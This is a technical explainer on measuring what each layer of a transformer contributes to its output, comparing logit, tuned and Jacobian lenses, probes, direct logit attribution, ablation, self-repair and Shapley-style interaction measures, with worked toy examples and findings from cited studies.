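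Each lens assigns every token a direction in the residual stream, and they also tested whether the model uses these directions. On the multi-step questions, removing the Jacobian lens's direction for the intermediate concept changed the output distribution about twice as much as removing either of the other lenses' directions. This is better evidence than a readable list of words, because a lens could show the right concept without finding the direction that later layers use.

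The lens can only read out concepts that are single tokens. That may not matter in a toy arithmetic task where every intermediate number is in the vocabulary, but no single token represents the pair of neighbouring states that a Markov-chain model stores. In Sonnet 4.5, the readouts were also mostly noise in the first third of the layers. Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether those layers contain nothing that the model could express in words or whether the lens fails to read what is there.

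### Can a fitted lens get ahead of the model?

The main objection to the tuned lens is that it can show an answer before the model has computed it. One prompt in the comparison had the answer "red", which the model could only reach by first identifying Mars. The Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens showed meaningless fragments before about 58 per cent of the model's depth, then "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers. The tuned lens gave "red" from 38 per cent onwards, with "Mars" further down its list of predictions in some layers.

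In toy models this problem can be extreme. Suppose the task is to add 3 to a number and then square the result, modulo 16, and the answer depends only on the current token. If the 16 embeddings are linearly independent, some matrix maps each one exactly to its final state. Fitting a tuned lens to $h_0$ would approach that solution, since it brings the loss to zero. The lens would then have memorised the 16 answers, and would give the correct square before layer 1 had added 3. Tasks that combine information from several positions are less vulnerable, because a map applied to one position can't recover information that attention hasn't yet moved there.

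Another problem arises when the lens's readout depends very little on the layer. In the first third of Sonnet 4.5, Gurnee and colleagues found that the tuned lens's matrix was practically the identity and the lens's advantage over the logit lens came almost entirely from the constant $b_l$. In the two-symbol Markov chain from the previous section, the readout could have a cross-entropy of 0.97 bits even if the layer's state contained no information about the current symbol, because the constant alone can give the long-run frequencies. That is not far from the optimum of 0.79, so a reader might wrongly conclude that the layer had already started to predict.

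The tuned lens does succeed at the task it was fitted for. It was the best predictor of Sonnet 4.5's next-token distribution at every depth, and the Jacobian lens was the worst, behind even the logit lens through most of the network. The tuned lens also doesn't rely mainly on features the model doesn't use. Belrose and colleagues searched for the directions that most affect the lens's readout at one layer of Pythia 410M, then erased each direction from the model's state. The effects on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89, and no direction was important to the lens but unimportant to the model.

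These results are compatible because the directions that best predict "red" can affect the output without being the ones that encode "Mars". The tuned lens therefore works well for finding the layer from which a linear map can predict the final answer, but it is a poor way to find the layer that computes that answer.

### Does an average Jacobian describe any single input?

The Jacobian lens has a different weakness, which is that it averages many derivatives. Each derivative describes the model near one particular state, and the average may not describe the model near any state. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, computed 768 single-input Jacobians for each of four open language models and found that the averages did not resemble the individual Jacobians.

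A small change to the two-dimensional example shows what can go wrong. On half the inputs, layer 2 writes $(y, -y)$ as before. On the other half, attention finds a symbol earlier in the sequence that reverses the meaning, and layer 2 writes $(-y, y)$. The average Jacobian is

$$\frac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \frac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

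This is the identity matrix, so the Jacobian lens becomes the logit lens and gives 0.50 for $h_1 = (0, 3)$. The model's final answer is always 0.95 or 0.05, but nothing in $h_1$ shows whether the reversing symbol is present, so 0.50 is a reasonable forecast. However, the readout doesn't show that layer 1 has supplied a number the answer depends on.

Gurnee and colleagues average on purpose. The Jacobian for a single prompt mixes the model's general tendency to express a concept with the use it happens to make of that concept in this prompt, and they want only the general part. Ostrow and colleagues worked out which directions survive the averaging. For a direction $v$ of length 1, with the average taken over later positions only, the strength of the lens's response is

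$$\|J_l v\| = a(v)\,\rho_\tau(v)\,\rho_c(v)$$

Here $a$ is the average size of the effect that a small change along $v$ has on the final states. The factor $\rho_\tau$ is the share of this effect that remains after averaging over later positions, and $\rho_c$ is the share that then remains after averaging over contexts. Both lie between 0 and 1. In the example with the reversing symbol, the effect of $y$ on the margin cancels between contexts. A strong response requires an effect that is large, lasts over many positions and points the same way in different contexts. It does not depend on how much the state varies along $v$.

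Tests of this theory used a toy Transformer with two layers, four heads per layer and a residual stream of width 128. Its tokens came from three hidden variables, each moving around a ring of states. The tokens revealed the variables only some of the time, so the model had to track them in between. In one experiment, the variables followed their regular motion with probabilities of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95 per step and otherwise jumped to a random state. Information about a more persistent variable stays useful for longer, so its effect should be larger. As predicted, the lens's strongest directions matched the three variables in order of persistence in every training run.

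In a second experiment, the variables moved 0, 2 or 4 places per step around a ring of eight. The faster a variable moves, the more its effects on successive positions cancel. The lens ranked the variables in the predicted order in every run at the earlier of the two depths tested, and in all but one run at the later depth. A third experiment reversed the meaning of some observations, as in the example above. The lens again ranked the variables in the predicted order, but the effects of the most often reversed variable cancelled much less than in an exact Bayesian calculation. The trained model apparently represented this variable more consistently. Averaging may therefore lose less in trained models than the theory suggests, but this experiment was the noisiest of the three.

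Derivatives can also miss a connection for a reason other than averaging. Suppose layer 2 adds 3 to the margin whenever $y$ is greater than 1 and otherwise adds nothing. At $y = 3$, a small change in $y$ has no effect, so the derivative is zero and the lens gives no weight to the coordinate that decides the answer. A fitted map would capture the connection. Tasks with yes-or-no intermediate results may well produce sharp steps like this, so a flat Jacobian readout in such a toy model is weak evidence that the information is missing.

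### Does the Jacobian lens work in small models?

Most of the evidence for the Jacobian lens comes from large models, and an attempt to reproduce its advantage in GPT-2 failed. The logit lens gave the model's own top prediction a better median rank than the Jacobian lens did at all 11 layers before the last in GPT-2 small (124 million parameters), and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. Fitting the Jacobian lens to GPT-2 small with 150 sequences instead of 30 made little difference.

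This was partly expected, because Gurnee and colleagues had also found the Jacobian lens to be the worst of the three at matching the next-token prediction. But the GPT-2 test also scored tokens one to five positions ahead, which should have suited the Jacobian lens, and it lost there too. The small number of sequences is not a convincing explanation either, since in Sonnet 4.5 as few as 10 were enough for the Jacobian lens to beat the other lenses at finding intermediate concepts. However, the GPT-2 test did not measure how well the lenses find intermediate concepts, and the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2. The result counts against using the Jacobian lens to forecast a small model's output, but it leaves open whether the lens can find intermediate results in such a model.

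For *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, the reviewer and two collaborators fitted the lens to a larger open model, Qwen 3.6 27B, with 25 prompts and got mixed results. They reproduced the findings on multilingual prompts and typing errors but not those on poetry and arithmetic, and they suspect the failures came from either their own mistake or the model's weaker abilities. On multi-step factual questions, swapping the direction for the final answer worked better than swapping the direction for the intermediate concept, so these questions gave no clear evidence of a separate intermediate step.

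Some details of the published method need to change for toy Transformers, which are usually far smaller than GPT-2. In Sonnet 4.5, Gurnee and colleagues took derivatives of the state before the last layer, because including that layer sometimes made the readouts noisier. In a two-layer model, that state is $h_1$. The Jacobian of $h_1$ with respect to itself is the identity matrix, so the lens at $h_1$ would be the same as the logit lens. A toy model therefore needs derivatives of the state after the last layer.

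The scale of the Jacobian also matters in a model without normalisation. The formula averages over all pairs of positions, while the published pseudocode sums the effects on later positions and averages only over $t$. *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026), which applies the lens to a different kind of network, also uses the sum. The two versions differ by a constant factor, which the final normalisation removes, but without normalisation they can give very different probabilities. If the sequences have 100 positions and each state affects only the output at its own position, just 100 of the 5,050 pairs have a nonzero derivative. In the original two-dimensional example, the sum then gives a probability of 0.95 after layer 1, but the average over pairs shrinks the margin from 3 to 0.06 and gives 0.51.

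### Fitting a probe to a known answer

On a toy task, one can also fit a linear probe directly to the known correct answer. Belrose and colleagues avoided training on correct answers because a probe may learn something that the model has not. Suppose a model of the two-symbol chain always gives 1 a probability of 0.4, even though its residual stream still distinguishes a 0 from a 1. A tuned lens would return 0.4 at every layer, but a probe fitted to the correct probabilities would return 0.2 after a 0 and 0.7 after a 1, which are predictions the model never makes.

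When the model's output is already correct, the two methods have nearly the same target, so a probe for the next-token distribution adds little. The main advantage of probes is that they can read out quantities other than predictions, such as a running total, the previous symbol or the belief state (the probability distribution over the data source's hidden states given the tokens so far). A lens that ends in the unembedding can read these out only if they happen to correspond to tokens. Ostrow and colleagues note that belief-state probes require researchers to know the correct belief state at every position, and suggest that the Jacobian lens could find the relevant directions without that knowledge. It did so in their toy model, but they still needed the known hidden variables to identify what the directions represented.

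A successful probe also doesn't show which layer produced the quantity. In the compiled model that calculates the fraction of tokens equal to "x", layer 1 marks each "x" with a 1. But the input dimensions of $h_0$ already distinguish "x" from every other token, so a linear probe can recover the mark perfectly before layer 1 has run. The kind of intervention that Barez and colleagues ask for would show that layer 2 reads only the mark, because changing the mark in $h_1$ would change the final fraction, while changing the copy of the token that remains in the input dimensions would not.

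## How much does each layer add directly to the answer?

Direct logit attribution measures the direct contribution of a single layer, whereas lenses and probes read the whole state after a layer. The method splits the final logits into one term for each write to the residual stream. It requires no training and only one run of the model.

### From layers to heads and tokens

The final normalisation subtracts the mean of the state's entries, divides by a scale $s$, multiplies each entry by a learned gain and may add a learned constant. Only $s$ depends on the input, so the other steps can be folded into the unembedding. Let $\tilde w_v$ be the resulting row for token $v$, and $b_v$ the constant left over. Then $z_v = \tilde w_v \cdot h_L / s + b_v$. Write $a_{l,i}$ for the output of attention head $i$ in layer $l$, and $m_l$ for the output of the layer's MLP. Since $h_L$ is the embedding plus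 all of these outputs,

$$z_v = \frac{\tilde w_v\cdot h_0}{s} + \sum_{l=1}^{L}\left(\sum_i \frac{\tilde w_v\cdot a_{l,i}}{s} + \frac{\tilde w_v\cdot m_l}{s}\right) + b_v$$

On any single input, $s$ is just a number, so the equation is exact. For a logit margin, $\tilde w_v$ becomes the difference between the two tokens' rows.

Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, applied this to Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers. Each prompt gave twelve sentences with arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar", and the model had to label a thirteenth. The model's actual margin averaged 0.68 nats (a nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms), and the sum of the terms matched it with an average error of 0.045 nats. Attention in the last six layers contributed 0.66 nats and attention in the nine layers before that contributed 0.14, while the late MLPs subtracted 0.11.

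Yet heads in those nine layers find the answer by attending to examples of the same class as the new sentence and copying their labels. Later heads turn the result into logits. When Gao and Gao copied the outputs of twenty such heads from an altered prompt with a lower margin, they reproduced about 60 per cent of the difference in margin. Direct attribution tends to favour late layers because it credits the component that writes the answer last.

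A head's output is a weighted sum over positions, so its term can be split by position. In *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023) did this for GPT-2 small on the phrase "A report about the Impressionists", after which the model's logit for "has" is 3.1 higher than for "have". Their method traced this difference to "report", the noun the verb must agree with. Because the state at one position gradually mixes information from several tokens, they also estimated each token's share of it. For example, if two positions add 10 and 4 to a logit, and "upon" makes up half of the first state and a quarter of the second, "upon" is credited with 5 + 1 = 6.

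Expressing contributions as percentages is risky because positive and negative contributions can cancel. Oskin found that a median of 53 units and attention channels made up 90 per cent of the net contribution to a prediction. For the same attributions, the median rose to 11,974 when the total was the sum of the positive contributions, and to 23,971, about half of the model's components, when it was the sum of all absolute values.

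### What does fixing the scale hide?

Removing a write also changes $s$, so the equation doesn't show what the margin would be without that write. Suppose the state has two coordinates, the normalisation divides by the state's length, and the margin is five times the first coordinate of the result. If $h_0 = (3, 0)$ and layer 1 writes $(0, 4)$, the final state has length 5 and the margin is 3. Direct attribution assigns all of this margin to $h_0$, but without layer 1 the margin would be 5. Now suppose $h_0 = (3, 4)$ and layer 1 also writes $(3, 4)$. Direct attribution assigns half of the margin, 1.5, to layer 1, although the margin is 3 with or without that layer.

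Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured this error for the attention heads of GPT-2 small. They subtracted each head's output from the final state, recalculated the normalisation and compared the change in the correct token's logit with the head's attribution. The average discrepancy was 49 per cent of the average change. They then replaced every normalisation with division by a constant, fine-tuning the model as they went, and the discrepancy fell to zero.

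The error may be smaller for margins because, as Oskin notes, a margin cancels any shift in the logits that all tokens share.

Some MLP units act almost entirely through the scale. These "confidence neurons" have large output weights but affect all logits about equally, so they contribute almost nothing to any margin directly. They can still lengthen the state, which shrinks every margin and makes the prediction less certain. Baroni and colleagues took three such units in GPT-2 medium and, one at a time, replaced their activations with their averages. The loss rose each time, but it did not change in the version of the model without normalisation.

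Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues (2026), in *READ*, developed a correction for a video classifier. It is not a Transformer, but it also adds each block's output to a stream and normalises the final state. They let a block's write grow from nothing to full size and average the gradient of the logit along the way. A gradient at a single point would be inaccurate, since the median block changed the stream by 24 per cent of its length and the first block by 97 per cent. Applied to the margin $M(h)$ that the logit lens reads from a state $h$, the method gives layer $l$

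$$\int_0^1 \nabla M(h_{l-1} + t\,g_l)\cdot g_l \; dt = M(h_l) - M(h_{l-1})$$

The corrected contribution is therefore the change in the logit-lens margin from one layer to the next. In the two examples it is −2 and 0, which matches the effect of removing layer 1. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) similarly describes the logit lens as reading running totals and normalising each one separately, and direct attribution as reading the individual terms. Without normalisation, the change in the logit-lens margin at each layer is exactly that layer's direct contribution.

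### Useful contributions and tolerated noise

A one-layer model without normalisation avoids the scale problem and has no later layers to respond to a write. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, trained one at Anthropic on English text and code. It has four attention heads, a residual stream of width 256, a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and 2.9 million parameters. Its logits are the sum of three paths:

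$$z = \underbrace{W_U h_0}_{\text{direct}} + \underbrace{W_U \textstyle\sum_i a_{1,i}}_{\text{attention}} + \underbrace{W_U m_1}_{\text{MLP}}$$

The direct path depends only on the current token and its position. The attention path adds information from the context. The MLP's input includes attention's output, so attention's total effect includes its influence on the third term as well as its direct contribution.

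In the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", the model correctly predicts "E" after the token "IN", but "E" is not the top token on any path. The direct path gives its highest score to "Mrs", the attention path to "ely" and the MLP path to "ATION". "E" ranks first overall because it scores fairly high on all three.

Turner and colleagues wanted to know which contributions improve the model's predictions and which are noise. They examined the connections in each path, such as the effect of the token "IN" on the logit of every other token. The largest of these effects is on "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. A connection like this can survive training because the direct path represents about 16.8 million pairs of tokens through only 256 dimensions. The pairs can't all have independent values, so strengthening a useful connection also changes others. The researchers call irrelevant or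 harmful connections "interference weights".

It scores each connection in two ways. Helpfulness is the average increase in loss when the connection is removed, so a harmful connection has a negative score. Effectiveness estimates how much the connection changes the output distribution, whether for better or worse. If a connection adds $a$ to the logit of token $j$, and $p_j$ is that token's final probability, its effectiveness is

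$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[a^2\,p_j(1-p_j)\right]$$

Effectiveness approximates a KL divergence. On a single input, adding 1 to a token's logit scores 0.125 nats if the token has probability 0.5, but only 0.0005 nats if it has probability 0.001. The connection from "IN" to "utions" was harmful, but its effectiveness was about a thousandth that of the strongest connections from "IN". Ranking by effectiveness moved "E" up to second place.

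To include the MLP, Turner and colleagues trained a second network to imitate it with units that are easier to interpret, giving about 331 million connections. Removing the least effective 70 per cent raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats. The most effective connections were overwhelmingly helpful, but in a random sample of 7,765 connections, 48 per cent were helpful on average. Even after the removal, tens of millions of connections that help a little would remain.

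A logit margin used to measure layers should therefore compare the correct token with a plausible wrong one. A layer can contribute heavily to the margin between "E" and "utions" while hardly affecting the prediction. The problem should be milder in toy tasks with fewer symbols than dimensions, because the direct path can then represent every pair independently.

### A contribution that a later layer erases

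With more layers, a large contribution can also be misleading if another layer cancels it. Elhage and colleagues had suggested that some components free up space in the residual stream by reading old information and writing its negative. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a clear case of this in GELU-4L, a four-layer language model with a residual stream of width 512.

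The researchers used the projection ratio $h\cdot b/\lVert b\rVert^2$ to measure how much of a head's output $b$ remained in a later state $h$. For one head in layer 1 (layer 0 in the paper), the ratio stayed close to 1 until the end of layer 2 and then fell almost to 0. Six of the eight attention heads in layer 3 wrote in the opposite direction and together removed about 91 per cent of the output. When the researchers hid the layer 1 head's output from the part of these heads that determines what they write, the ratio after layer 3's attention was 0.91 instead of 0.12. The layer 3 heads were therefore responding to the layer 1 head's output.

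Suppose layer 1's write adds 2 to a margin and layer 3 erases nine tenths of that write. Direct attribution gives +2 to layer 1 and −1.8 to layer 3, so the two layers appear to have large, opposing effects on the answer. But if no other component uses the write, removing it lowers the margin by only 0.2, because layer 3 then has nothing to erase. In GELU-4L, the early head's contribution to the margin between the top two tokens had a correlation of −0.70 with the erasing heads' contribution. On average, the erasing heads cancelled about 61 per cent of the early head's contribution.

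Janiak and colleagues then wrote four prompts for which attribution made the early head look important. One was "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", which the model continues with "bottom". They replaced the head's input with unrelated text 300 times, and its attributed support for "bottom" over "top" hardly changed, so that support didn't come from anything in the prompt. The same test strongly affected the other heads with high attributions. A constant push towards "bottom" could still be real, but the cancellation suggests that this one is mostly an artefact. The study covers only one head in one model, but it shows that the problem can occur even with four layers. Janiak and colleagues recommend testing prompts with different correct answers and also using patching.

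Direct attribution can also miss a contribution, as it does for the first layer of the compiled "x"-counting model. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) describes the same problem for heads whose output points towards the answer only after a later MLP transforms it.

### How large is each step?

Researchers also measure how far each layer moves the prediction or the state, without dividing up the final logits. In the table, $M_l$ is the logit margin of the readout after layer $l$.

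| Measure | Definition | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Change in margin | $M_l - M_{l-1}$ | Changes to all other tokens |
| KL divergence between readouts | $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_l \,\Vert\, p_{l-1})$ | Whether the prediction improved |
| Stabilisation depth | First layer from which the top token stays the same | Changes in confidence |
| Relative write size | $\lVert g_l\rVert / \lVert h_{l-1}\rVert$ | The direction of the write |
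| Write–stream cosine | $\cos(g_l, h_{l-1})$ | New information written during an erasure |

The last two don't require a lens, whereas the others depend on which lens is used.

*Belief-Trajectory Energy* measures each step with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of the KL divergence. It averages the KL divergences of the two readouts from their midpoint $r = (p_{l-1}+p_l)/2$:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(p_{l-1}, p_l) = \tfrac{1}{2}D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{l-1} \,\Vert\, r) + \tfrac{1}{2}D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_l \,\Vert\, r)$$

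The result is never more than $\log 2$, or 1 bit. In the four-token example from the first section, where one token rises from 0.25 to 0.7, the step is 0.15 bits. For small steps, the measure is about one eighth of the probability-weighted variance of the logit changes. Adding the same amount to every logit therefore has no effect on the measure, and changing the logits of very unlikely tokens has little effect.

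The steps of a trajectory can add up to much more than the change from its first readout to its last, because if one layer makes a token more likely and a later layer reverses this, both steps count. In Llama 3.1 8B, steps in the middle layers were larger on harder problems, with correlations between 0.33 and 0.66 on four sets of reasoning problems. But step size also depends on what the model has learned. In OLMo-2-7B, the average step in the middle layers rose from 0.013 nats before training to 0.093 after. Fine-tuning Llama on solutions to competition mathematics problems made its steps 22 per cent smaller on a test set of such problems.

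Stabilisation depth is easier to interpret but gives less information. Gong, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Depth Help?*, measured it in a 24-layer Transformer that classifies rows of data tables. For 72 per cent of the rows, the predicted class stopped changing by the tenth layer, but the internal states kept changing substantially, especially near the output. In a toy task with two symbols, the top symbol could settle once its probability reaches 0.51, even if the correct probability is 0.7 and later layers still have to add the difference.

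Relative write size tends to fall with depth because the stream grows as layers add to it. If the embedding and all the writes have equal length and are at right angles to each other, the stream before layer $l$ is $\sqrt{l}$ times as long as one write. The ratio is then 1 at layer 1, 0.5 at layer 4 and 0.25 at layer 16, although every layer adds the same amount. In Llama 3.1 70B, however, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, found that the ratio held fairly steady through the first half of the layers, dropped sharply near the middle and rose again in the last few. Growth of the stream would explain a gradual decline, but the sharp drop needs another explanation. Growth also makes neighbouring states more alike. In the equal-length example, the states before and after layer 16 have a cosine of 0.97. Gahtan and Galil (2026), in *The Residual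 Stream's Effective Depth*, found even greater similarity between layers in most of the sixteen language models they tested. They attribute it largely to correlated writes and do not consider it evidence that the models leave layers unused.

The cosine between a layer's write and the residual stream is meant to show what kind of change the layer makes. Csordás and colleagues read a value near zero as adding a new feature, a negative value as erasing a feature and a positive value as strengthening an existing one. In Llama 3.1 70B, the cosine was mostly negative for much of the first half of the layers and turned positive near the middle. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) describes comparing the write with the state after the write is added. That state already contains the write, so even a completely new feature gives a positive cosine.

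Csordás and colleagues warn that the cosine can't reveal new features in a write that also erases or strengthens old ones. If the stream is $(1, 0)$ and a layer writes $(-0.5, 5)$, the cosine is −0.1, which suggests slight erasure, although most of the write is new. The cosine is also −0.1 when a layer completely erases an earlier write, by writing its exact negative, if that earlier write is one tenth as long as the whole stream and at right angles to the rest of it.

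## What happens when a layer is removed or its output replaced?

Direct attribution and step sizes describe an ordinary run of the model, so they can't show what the output would be without a particular layer. Measuring a layer's total effect requires ablating it and running the later layers again on the altered state.

A two-layer model can show how a layer's total effect can differ from its direct contribution. Suppose there is no normalisation and the state is a single number $h$, which is also the logit margin. The state starts at 0, and layer 1 adds 3. Layer 2 adds $2 - 0.5h$, where $h$ is the margin it receives, so on this input it adds 0.5. The readouts are 0, 3 and 3.5, and the direct contributions are 3 and 0.5.

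Without layer 1, layer 2 receives 0 and writes 2. The final margin falls from 3.5 to 2, so the total effect of layer 1 is 1.5, half of its direct contribution. Without layer 2, the final margin is 3, so the total effect of layer 2 is 0.5. This equals its direct contribution, because there is no later layer whose output could change.

### What should replace the write?

The simplest ablation sets a write to zero. Zeroing a whole layer's write is the same as skipping the layer, since the state passes through unchanged. If only the attention output is set to zero, the layer's MLP still runs.

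Setting a layer's output to zero can do damage unrelated to the current input, because the layer may write much the same vector on every input and later layers may depend on it. Mean ablation keeps this constant part by replacing the output with its average over many inputs. Resample ablation instead uses the layer's output on another input chosen at random, so later layers receive a vector that the layer does sometimes produce.

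To compare the three in the example, suppose layer 1 writes +3 on half of all inputs and −1 on the other half, so its average write is 1. If $c$ replaces layer 1's write, layer 2 writes $2 - 0.5c$ and the final margin is $2 + 0.5c$.

| Replacement for layer 1's write | Final margin | Fall from 3.5 | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 2 | 1.5 | What if layer 1 wrote nothing? |
| Its average, 1 | 2.5 | 1 | What if it wrote the same thing on every input? |
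| Its write on an input of the other kind, −1 | 1.5 | 2 | What if it had processed that input instead? |

Resampling from an input of the same kind changes nothing, so over many random draws the margin averages 2.5, the same as with mean ablation. The two agree only because layer 2 responds linearly. If layer 2 wrote $h^2$ instead, it would write 1 after mean ablation but an average of 5 after resampling. Layer 1 never writes exactly 1, so mean ablation puts layer 2 in a state that never occurs in ordinary use, as does zero ablation.

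Whether a layer seems to help or harm can depend on what replaces its output, so a reported effect means little unless the replacement is also stated. Layer 2 writes 0.5 on the first kind of input. On the other kind, it receives −1 and writes 2.5, so its average write is 1.5. Replacing its write with zero on the first kind of input lowers the margin from 3.5 to 3, so the layer helps compared with writing nothing. Replacing it with the average instead raises the margin to 4.5, so the layer hurts compared with writing its average.

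Resampling is noisy. For each ablation, the experiments in *The Hydra Effect* used replacement outputs from 15 other prompts. On average, these brought the ablated layer's direct contribution close to zero, but the effect of individual replacements varied widely.

A smaller margin also doesn't always mean a worse prediction, since a model can be overconfident. In a toy task, researchers can instead measure how much an ablation increases the output's divergence from the correct distribution.

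### Self-repair

When layer 1 is missing, layer 2 contributes 1.5 more than usual, which is called self-repair. In 2023, *The Hydra Effect* found surprisingly large self-repair in a language model with 7 billion parameters, after ablating every attention and MLP sublayer on 1,209 factual prompts. An ablation was expected to have an effect at least as large as the lost direct contribution, since it also deprives later layers of their usual input. In most layers and on most prompts, the effect was smaller.

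The compensating attention layer mentioned in the first section accounted for part of the difference. The late MLPs, which normally push the leading token down, also pushed it down less. In the middle layers, these responses together restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit. Layer 2 in the example restores 50 per cent. The earliest layers contributed almost nothing directly, but ablating them had large total effects.

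Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the measurement to single attention heads and ordinary text. If $\Delta z$ is the change in the correct token's logit and $\Delta d$ is the change in the ablated head's direct contribution, then

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta z - \Delta d$$

With margins instead of logits, the example gives $-1.5 - (-3) = 1.5$. For many heads in Pythia-1B, resample ablation on a million tokens lowered the correct token's logit by less than the head's direct contribution to it. This repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. On some tokens it exceeded the loss, so removing a helpful head raised the correct token's logit.

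Some of the repaired heads were in the last layer. In Pythia models, attention and the MLP of a layer read the same input, so nothing came after these heads except the final normalisation. If it divides by $s$ before the ablation and by $s'$ afterwards, the logit $z$ changes by

$$\Delta z = \left(\frac{s}{s'} - 1\right) z + \frac{s}{s'}\,\Delta d$$

If the removed write pointed the same way as the rest of the state, $s'$ is smaller than $s$. If a head contributes 0.5 to a logit of 10 and $s/s'$ is 1.02, removing the head lowers the logit by 0.31 instead of 0.5. If the ratio is 1.06, removing the head raises the logit by 0.07. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this effect may account for about 30 per cent of self-repair.

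The type of ablation matters here too. For one head in Pythia-160M, chosen because it shows the effect clearly, resample ablation reduced the scale on 91 per cent of the tokens where the head contributed most, mean ablation on 99 per cent and zero ablation on all of them. This repair has little to do with how the model computes its answer.

It isn't obvious why a model should compensate for damage that it never suffers in ordinary use. Dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network, would be a natural explanation, but the model in *The Hydra Effect* was trained without it. The two-layer example needs no backup mechanism at all. The final margin can be written as

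$$h_2 = h_1 + 0.5\,(4 - h_1)$$

so layer 2 moves the margin halfway to 4, from 3 to 3.5 or from 0 to 2. Any layer that improves a guess in this way makes a larger correction when the guess is worse. Self-repair is therefore what the iterative-inference hypothesis predicts, as Rushing and Nanda also point out, though they describe their evidence for the hypothesis as preliminary.

The same rule can also be described as layer 2 adding 2 and erasing half of the margin it receives, so there is less to erase when layer 1 is missing. In a model with many dimensions, researchers can look for erasure in ordinary runs by checking whether a layer's write points against an earlier layer's write. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues did this on about 100,000 tokens in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026). In five of seven model families, neighbouring layers tended to write in partly opposite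 directions, with an average cosine of about −0.2. Layers further apart showed no such tendency. The pattern was absent early in the training of OLMo 7B and began to appear about a fifth of the way through.

They also changed the strength of a layer's write and found that the next layer's correction changed to match. They suggest that layers write candidate features and the following layers remove the unsuitable ones. If so, part of what an ablation study counts as self-repair is a correction that the intact model makes all the time. This can't be the whole explanation, because the opposing pattern is missing in GPT-2, where earlier work had already found backup heads. The cosine can also miss a correction. In the example, layer 2 erases half of layer 1's write, but because it also adds 2, both writes are positive.

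### Dividing the credit when layers interact

Direct contributions and total effects disagree because the two layers don't act independently. Let $F^S$ be the final margin when only the layers in the set $S$ run. In the example,

$$F^{\varnothing} = 0, \qquad F^{\{1\}} = 3, \qquad F^{\{2\}} = 2, \qquad F^{\{1,2\}} = 3.5$$

Two independent layers would give 3 + 2 = 5. The difference is the interaction:

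$$F^{\{1,2\}} - F^{\{1\}} - F^{\{2\}} + F^{\varnothing} = 3.5 - 3 - 2 + 0 = -1.5$$

A negative interaction means the layers' combined effect is smaller than the sum of their separate effects. In the Markov-chain model from the first section, the interaction is positive because the second layer is useful only if the first has stored the pairs of states.

Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide the total between the layers without favouring either. They average what a layer adds over all the orders in which one could add the layers to the model, while the layers themselves always run in their normal sequence. Layer 1 adds 3 if it goes in first and 1.5 if it goes in second, which averages to 2.25. Layer 2 adds 2 or 0.5, which averages to 1.25. The four ways of scoring the layers differ only in how they treat the interaction:

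| Measure | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Sum | Treatment of the −1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of each layer alone | 3 | 2 | 5 | Left out |
| Direct contribution | 3 | 0.5 | 3.5 | All charged to layer 2 |
| Total effect | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 | Charged in full to both |
| Shapley value | 2.25 | 1.25 | 3.5 | Half charged to each |

Total effects needn't add up to the final margin, so it's a mistake to turn them into percentages of the prediction. Shapley values do add up, but they split the interaction equally only by convention. One could argue that layer 2 should get credit for the whole interaction because it is the layer that responds, which gives the direct contributions again. Shapley values also need a run for every subset of layers, which is practical for a small toy model but takes almost 17 million runs per input for a 24-layer model.

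### Interactions among more than two layers

Kim and Lim (2026), in *Functional Depth Is Learned*, extend the interaction to larger sets. Here $F^S(h)$ is the state that results from running only the layers in $S$, in their normal order, on a starting state $h$. For a set $T$ of layers, the connected component is

$$U_T(h) = \sum_{S \subseteq T} (-1)^{|T|-|S|}\, F^S(h)$$

where $|S|$ is the number of layers in $S$. With three layers, this takes the result of running all three, subtracts the results for the three pairs, adds back the results for the single layers and subtracts the starting state. What remains is the part of the result that no smaller set of layers explains. For a pair, with layer $i$ before layer $j$, the formula reduces to

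$$U_{\{i,j\}}(h) = g_j\big(h + g_i(h)\big) - g_j(h)$$

which is the change in the later layer's write caused by the earlier layer. In the example, that is 0.5 − 2 = −1.5.

To compare models, they divide the length of $U_T$ by the length of the last layer's actual write. This normalised value can exceed 1, and in the example it is 1.5/0.5 = 3. They computed it for sets of two to six adjacent layers in five Pythia models, OLMo-1B and Amber-7B, at the start and end of pretraining. For OLMo and Amber, "start" means the earliest published version, which had already had some training.

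| Model | 2 layers | 3 layers | 6 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.35 → 0.62 | 0.14 → 0.54 | 0.02 → 0.98 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.30 → 0.54 | 0.11 → 0.54 | 0.02 → 1.40 |
| OLMo-1B | 0.39 → 0.80 | 0.19 → 0.74 | 0.07 → 1.08 |
| Amber-7B | 0.30 → 0.52 | 0.12 → 0.36 | 0.03 → 0.37 |

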